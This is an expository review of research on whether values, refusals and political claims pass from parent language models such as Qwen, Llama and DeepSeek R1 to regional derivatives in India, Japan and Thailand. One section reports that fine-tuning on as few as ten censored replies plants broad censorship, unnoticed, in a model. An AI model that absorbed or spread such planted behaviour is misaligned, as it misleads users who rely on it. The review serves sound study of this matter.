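A developer who adapts a released model for one country trains it further, and the parent model's leaning may not survive. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning data changed a model's stance on immigration within the first tenth of a training run. The adapted model's score alone does not show whether the leaning survived, because a Japanese model built on Qwen that answers like Qwen might have given the same answers if its developers had started from Llama.

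### A comparison that can show inheritance

Let $P$ be the parent's score on some value and $D$ the derivative's. Suppose local training preserves a share $r$ of the differences between parents and adds a pull $L$ of its own:

$$D = L + rP$$

If $r$ is 1, differences between parents carry over in full, and if $r$ is 0, the derivative's score depends only on local training. Scores from a single parent and its derivative are not enough to separate the two terms. For example, a parent score of 2 and a derivative score of 5 fit $r = 1$ with $L = 3$ and $r = 0$ with $L = 5$ equally well.

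Now suppose a second parent scores 6, and the same local training produces a derivative that also scores 6. Then

$$r = \frac{D_A - D_B}{P_A - P_B} = \frac{5 - 6}{2 - 6} = 0.25$$

and $L$ is 4.5. A quarter of the difference between the parents has survived.

This calculation assumes that local training affects both parents in the same way, and it needs parents that differ clearly. If each derivative's score has a standard error of 0.3, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.42. Dividing by a gap of 4 between the parents gives $r$ an uncertainty of about 0.11, but dividing by a gap of 0.5 gives 0.85, which is too large to be useful. Many chat models give similar answers to broad value questions, so inheritance should be easier to detect where parents disagree sharply, as Qwen and Llama do on Chinese politics.

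Researchers have mostly studied models that companies had already released, so they could not hold the local training constant. Thailand and Japan come close to offering a usable comparison, because each has local models built on different parent models. According to *Typhoon-S* (2026), the Thai model ThaiLLM-8B is Qwen3-8B-Base trained on a further 64 billion tokens of Thai text, while an earlier Thai model, Typhoon-Llama3-8B, was built on Llama. Japan has many derivatives of Qwen, and *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) includes a Japanese derivative of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in its comparison of regional models. But the developers used different training data, so a difference in values between two such derivatives could come from the parent model or from the data.

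It can also be hard to identify a model's parent. Ito and Takaguchi list both Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek R1 as parents of one Japanese model. Others on their list start from a base model and receive their own post-training, so comparing them with the parent's chat version mixes the effect of local text with the effect of different post-training.

### Six Indian models and American opinion

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of regional models' values. It compares six models made for Indian users (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, AryaBhatta and Gajendra) with six global ones, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-3.1-24B.

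Agarwal and colleagues first placed the models on the cultural map, asking each of the ten questions 100 times. When the questions were in English and the prompt named no country, every Indian model was further from India on the map than the United States is. They conclude that an average American represents Indian values better than any of these models. The comparison is a little unfair, because a country's position is an average over many people, and a model's position also changes with the wording of the prompt.

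Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20 per cent closer to India, but the Indian models only 6 per cent closer. Under some of the alternative prompts, Sarvam-M came closer to India than the United States is, but its parent, Mistral-3.1-24B, came closer still.

The second test used 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans disagree. Agarwal and colleagues measured the similarity $S$ of two answer distributions as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, so identical distributions score 1. They then calculated how far each model $m$ leans towards one country, as a share of the largest lean possible on that question:

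$$\text{nCAD} = \frac{S(m, \text{India}) - S(m, \text{US})}{1 - S(\text{India}, \text{US})}$$

They call this the normalised cultural alignment differential. Suppose a model's answers have a similarity of 0.45 to India's and 0.60 to America's, and the two countries' answers have a similarity of 0.50 to each other. The score is −0.15/0.50 = −0.30, a lean of 30 per cent towards the United States. A model's distances from two countries can't differ by more than the distance between those countries, so the score always lies between −1 and 1.

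When asked in English, no Indian model leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, and Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda leaned significantly towards American opinion. Sarvam-M leaned by 22 per cent, slightly more than its parent model. When Agarwal and colleagues put both the questions and the instructions in Hindi, AryaBhatta and Gajendra leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, but only by 7 and 4 per cent respectively.

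One of the 94 questions asks whether military rule would be a good way of governing the country. In India, 30 per cent of respondents called it very good and 17 per cent very bad, compared with 4 and 63 per cent in the United States. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, which is far more one-sided than the responses in either country.

### What the parent pairs add

Most of these results compare Indian models with global models that are not their parents. For four of the Indian models, the study includes a version of the parent. The average similarities, with questions in English, were as follows:

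| Parent and derivative | Parent's similarity to India / US | Derivative's similarity to India / US | India minus US, parent | India minus US, derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-3.1-24B, Sarvam-M | 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.55 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Gemma 7B, AryaBhatta | 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.57 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| Llama 2 7B, Airavata | 0.47 / 0.51 | 0.58 / 0.59 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B, Gajendra | 0.47 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.61 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

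These figures are more favorable to local training than the study's conclusions are. All four derivatives match Indian opinion more closely than their parent models do. Sarvam-M also moved closer to American opinion by about the same amount, so its lean hardly changed. A difference of 0.01 over 94 questions is too small to interpret. In the other three pairs, the American lean almost disappeared.

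However, a model can lose its lean by answering less decisively. Indian answers on military rule are much more evenly spread than American ones. Based on the published percentages, a model choosing at random among the five options (including "refused") would score about +0.6 on this question, well over halfway to the Indian end of the scale. Agarwal and colleagues also averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options, so a model that always picks option A would get an even spread and could look fairly Indian. Indecisive answering may well explain the scores of AryaBhatta, Airavata and Gajendra, which performed only slightly better than chance on some of the study's other tests.

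The parent models are also too similar to allow an estimate of $r$. Gemma and Llama 2 differ in lean by only 0.07, and the developers of the derivatives used different data.

Another problem is that Agarwal and colleagues compared such models with the instruction-tuned versions of their parents, although developers often build them from a base model. They justify this by saying that instruction tuning adds no new factual knowledge, which is a reasonable defence for a knowledge test. But instruction tuning can change a model's opinions, so the table may partly reflect differences between two companies' post-training.

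### Knowledge of India and help with writing

Agarwal and colleagues used 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs to test the models' knowledge of India separately from their default answers. Gajendra scored 45 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for its parent, and Airavata scored 52. Sarvam-M fell from 81 to 79 per cent, and AryaBhatta rose from 50 to 53.

The study reports all four changes as statistically significant, but its significance tests treat 120 repetitions of each question as separate observations. A change of two or three percentage points on 46 questions amounts to about one question. There was a larger drop on an etiquette test, in which the models judged whether somebody's behaviour was acceptable in India. Mistral answered 61 per cent correctly and Sarvam-M 35 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. In one example, Sarvam-M accepted passing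 the salt with the left hand only, which many Indians consider disrespectful. The estimate is rough because it rests on 29 Indian scenarios, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

These questions were in English, which could conceal some local knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) examined about 80 models, including Arabic, Greek, Persian and Polish derivatives, and separated their skill in a language from the cultural knowledge they could use in it. The models were generally more proficient in English but had better access to local knowledge in the local language. When Agarwal and colleagues asked their questions about Indian customs in Hindi, Sarvam-M's score dropped to 55 per cent and Mistral's to 58, so the models' weaker Hindi may have outweighed any advantage from using the local language.

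In the writing experiment, 115 people in India wrote about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote unaided, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for food and public figures, 92 per cent were not Indian; they included pizza and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, GPT-4o suggested Christmas and Sarvam-M suggested Diwali, though Sarvam-M also suggested a barbecue to one participant who chose India's Independence Day.

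Essays written with Sarvam-M were slightly more similar to unaided Indian essays than those written with GPT-4o (0.575 compared with 0.559). The difference is barely significant, and the analysis does not account for each participant having written four pieces. When the prompt said the user was Indian, all of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions still contained phrases like "spices that tell a story". The experiment gives good evidence of how a regional model behaves in use but little evidence of inheritance, because it compared Sarvam-M with GPT-4o and not with Sarvam-M's parent model, Mistral.

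Agarwal and colleagues suspect that a small amount of local data cannot offset pretraining on mostly Western text. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Indian languages, so some of the "local" training had no local content. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) supports part of Agarwal and colleagues' explanation. It estimates the mix of languages in open models' pretraining data from the text the models generate, and finds a larger share of English than in a general web crawl. Neither study changed the pretraining data to see whether the values changed.

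### Refusals in Japanese derivatives of Qwen

Chinese rules require AI services for the public to uphold "socialist core values". A 2024 standard calls for developers to test their models on questions the models should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95 per cent. Qwen's developers therefore have a reason to train in refusals that a Japanese company wouldn't need, so finding them in a Japanese model built on Qwen is good evidence that the model inherited them.

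Ito and Takaguchi asked 25 models 300 questions in Chinese about the political system, national security and national unity. The questions came from a test set created by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot answer", and as a reservation if it contained one such as "as an AI language model".

| Group | Models | Refusal or reservation |
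|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 17 | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% |
| Llama models | 4 | 5.8% |

The derivatives' refusal rates varied widely around their average. Two never refused, one refused in 11 per cent of cases and one in 35.7 per cent. All four had continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that training alone cannot explain why the refusals disappeared in two. Some may have started from a Qwen base model and others from a chat model that already refused, but readers cannot check this because Ito and Takaguchi do not name the four models.

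Without the names, readers also can't compare a derivative with its own parent. The average for Chinese models is a poor substitute, because it includes Baichuan models that hardly ever refused. The nine Qwen models' refusal rates averaged 54 per cent and ranged from 30 to 67. If the derivatives' parents were typical, even the derivative that refused most often did so less than its parent. A Japanese derivative of Llama would have shown how much refusal Japanese developers add themselves, but the Western group contains only Meta's own models.

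This gap is more serious because many of the questions ask for help with subversion, such as how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, and a model with ordinary safety training might also refuse them. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3 per cent, more than three of the four derivatives did. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in a public set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, where an OpenAI model also refused about 83 per cent. Refusing such a question is therefore weak evidence that a model has a Chinese parent.

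A programme run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency registered some derivatives as "domestic base models". The label describes who did the last part of the training. Ito and Takaguchi advise caution in using the label, and their results support this, although the paper does not make clear whether the model that refused most often was registered.

### Political claims that a refusal count misses

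A model can also answer a question by stating an official position as fact. When asked about organising a separatist movement in Taiwan, one Japanese derivative replied that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. Another called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Neither printed answer contains a refusal phrase, so the keyword method would probably have counted both as ordinary answers.

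Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored, after removing any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. R1 answered 97.3 per cent of the prompts with a stock statement favourable to China and openly refused only 2.7 per cent.

A model may also change the subject. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. For 12 topics, they got an error or an empty reply. For another 72, R1's written reasoning mentioned the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's words. A search for apologies would miss nearly all of these 72 answers, though a few may have paraphrased the topic. The researchers also used DeepSeek's own online service, which blocked some requests before the model could answer. *What a Model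 Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that such filters affect only the provider's service, while restrictions in the weights carry over to every copy and derivative.

Ito and Takaguchi's follow-up on Southeast Asia, *Political Features of Qwen-Derived Large Language Models*, partly addresses the scoring problem. It still counts keywords to detect open refusals, but also uses another language model to identify evasive answers. The original Qwen model followed official narratives most closely, and several derivatives followed them less closely. The derivatives varied widely, as they had in the Japanese study, so this variation is not limited to one country's developers.

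Both studies used questions in Chinese, but most users of a Japanese or Thai model will write in another language. When Naseh and colleagues translated the prompts that R1 had censored in English, the model censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. A test in Chinese might therefore overstate how much censorship a Japanese user would see.

The opposite can also happen. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status and marked whether the answers acknowledged its sovereignty. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, reports that 15 of the models were inconsistent between languages, but the paper's figures show that at least four were perfectly consistent. Ten questions are also too few to rank models. Still, a derivative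 that seems free of official claims in one language may make them in another.

### Models distilled from DeepSeek

A model can also acquire behaviour from a model that is not its parent. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on replies written by a larger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models whose weights came from Qwen and Llama.

Naseh and colleagues gave these six models the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. The models censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of them. The training examples probably contained very few political replies, so the smaller models picked up R1's reasoning style but little of its political behaviour. Some of that behaviour may remain, since *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) lists national leaders and the Communist Party among the refusal topics it found in the largest of the six. A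 model may have learned that a topic is sensitive and still answer most questions about it.

A few examples are enough to pass on the censorship. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added some of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. With ten of these replies, the model censored its answers to 82 per cent of 200 other prompts about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5 per cent. It also censored more answers on other sensitive Chinese topics, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell.

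A company could therefore start from Llama, generate some of its training data with R1, and end up with political behaviour that neither Meta nor the company intended and that testing Llama would not reveal.

Further training can also undo the behaviour. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups fine-tuned R1 itself on factual answers to questions it had avoided. The resulting models refused less and kept their reasoning ability. This makes the spread among the Japanese derivatives less surprising, since a small difference in the fine-tuning data might determine whether refusals persist.

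### Arabic, Thai and Nordic models

Evidence from other regions mostly concerns knowledge rather than values. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions from school, civil service and citizenship exams. Two were derivatives of Llama 3, so they can be compared with Meta's 8-billion-parameter version. The Thai model scored 45.8 per cent on the Thai questions, compared with 47.1 for Llama 3, and the Nordic model scored 61.4 per cent on the Norwegian ones, compared with 62.4. The gaps are about three questions and one question, respectively. Across all six languages in the study, the Nordic model averaged 49 per cent, compared with 62 for Llama 3.

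Training on more local text may change a model's values more. *Typhoon-S* reports that its instruction-tuned version of ThaiLLM-8B clearly outperformed a highly multilingual model on tests of Thai usage and local knowledge, but those tests don't measure values either.

A Western lean in a regional derivative does not prove that the lean came from its parent model. Chae and colleagues cite work by Naous and colleagues, who found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic text. Such models have no English-language parent, so the bias must come from the Arabic text, some of which may be translated or about Western subjects.

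The mix of languages in pretraining seems to matter. *PakBBQ* (2025) summarises a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that simulated surveys in Egypt and the United States. Models matched a culture's answers better when they were asked in that culture's main language and when they were pretrained on a suitable mix of the languages its people use. A developer who only fine-tunes a finished model cannot change that mix.

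### Training on a language or on values

Local text teaches a model a language and perhaps some facts, but it may say little about what local people value. Developers can instead train directly on text that reflects local values. In a study by Jinnai, a model fine-tuned on English text that reflected Japanese moral norms outperformed one fine-tuned on Japanese text that reflected Western norms. The content of the data seems to have mattered more than its language.

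Testing a fine-tuned model and its parent in different languages can make local training look more effective than it was. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested 13 existing models with an adapted Political Compass in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi, and native speakers checked the translations. GPT models scored as libertarian-left in English and authoritarian-left in the Pakistani languages. A researcher who tested a model fine-tuned for Urdu in Urdu and its parent in English might attribute a similar shift to local training, even if the parent would also have shown it in Urdu.

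In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Czolgowski and Iyasele tested training aimed at models' values. They asked Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Qwen3-4B how important God is in life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The models answered as 63 types of person from China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by age, sex and education. The researchers compared the answers with the World Values Survey using the earth mover's distance, divided by 9 so that it runs from 0 to 1.

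Qwen was furthest from the Chinese respondents, at 0.436. More than half of them chose 1, while Qwen, answering as a Chinese person, mostly chose 7 or 8. Qwen did not reproduce Chinese opinion on religion even when told to, although Chinese political rules may shape its answers about Taiwan. A derivative that inherits Qwen's answer to this question will not give a typical Chinese answer.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then picked the five types of person that Bielik and Qwen each portrayed worst, and trained an adapter on those groups' most common survey answers. They left out every question about religion, so the question about God tested whether the training carried over to a new subject.

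| | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups used in training | 5 American | 5 Chinese |
| Training examples | 1,180 | 1,003 |
| Change in distance, trained groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Change, other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Change, Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Change, other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |

Bielik improved on all five trained groups. The other rows suggest that it did so simply because its answers moved up the scale for everybody, which helped with religious Slovaks and hurt with secular Chinese. Czolgowski and Iyasele instead take the improvement as evidence that Bielik learned something general about Americans. If it had, it should also have improved on the remaining American groups, but it got worse on half of them.

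The training may also have taught Bielik to choose higher numbers, whatever the question. With only one question that was not in the training, researchers cannot distinguish such a habit from knowledge of religious Americans unless they also ask it with the scale reversed.

The study also cannot show whether the training changed Bielik's value prior, because every prompt told the model whom to portray. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trains models to predict how Chinese and American groups' survey answers change over time. It does report results for seen and unseen questions separately, but it too measures how well models predict other people's answers.

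Naseh and colleagues needed only ten examples to make a model censor most questions about Taiwan, whereas more than a thousand survey answers were not enough to make Bielik represent American religion reliably. One likely reason is that censorship links an easily recognised topic to a nearly fixed reply, so a little training can add or remove it. A broad value has to affect answers to questions that share no wording, so a developer has no short list of replies to correct. A particular claim, such as that Taiwan belongs to China, is probably harder to change than a refusal but easier than a broad value, because it can appear in a history lesson or a travel guide as well as in reply to a direct question. If so, a local developer could remove every refusal while leaving the claims and the broader values largely unchanged.
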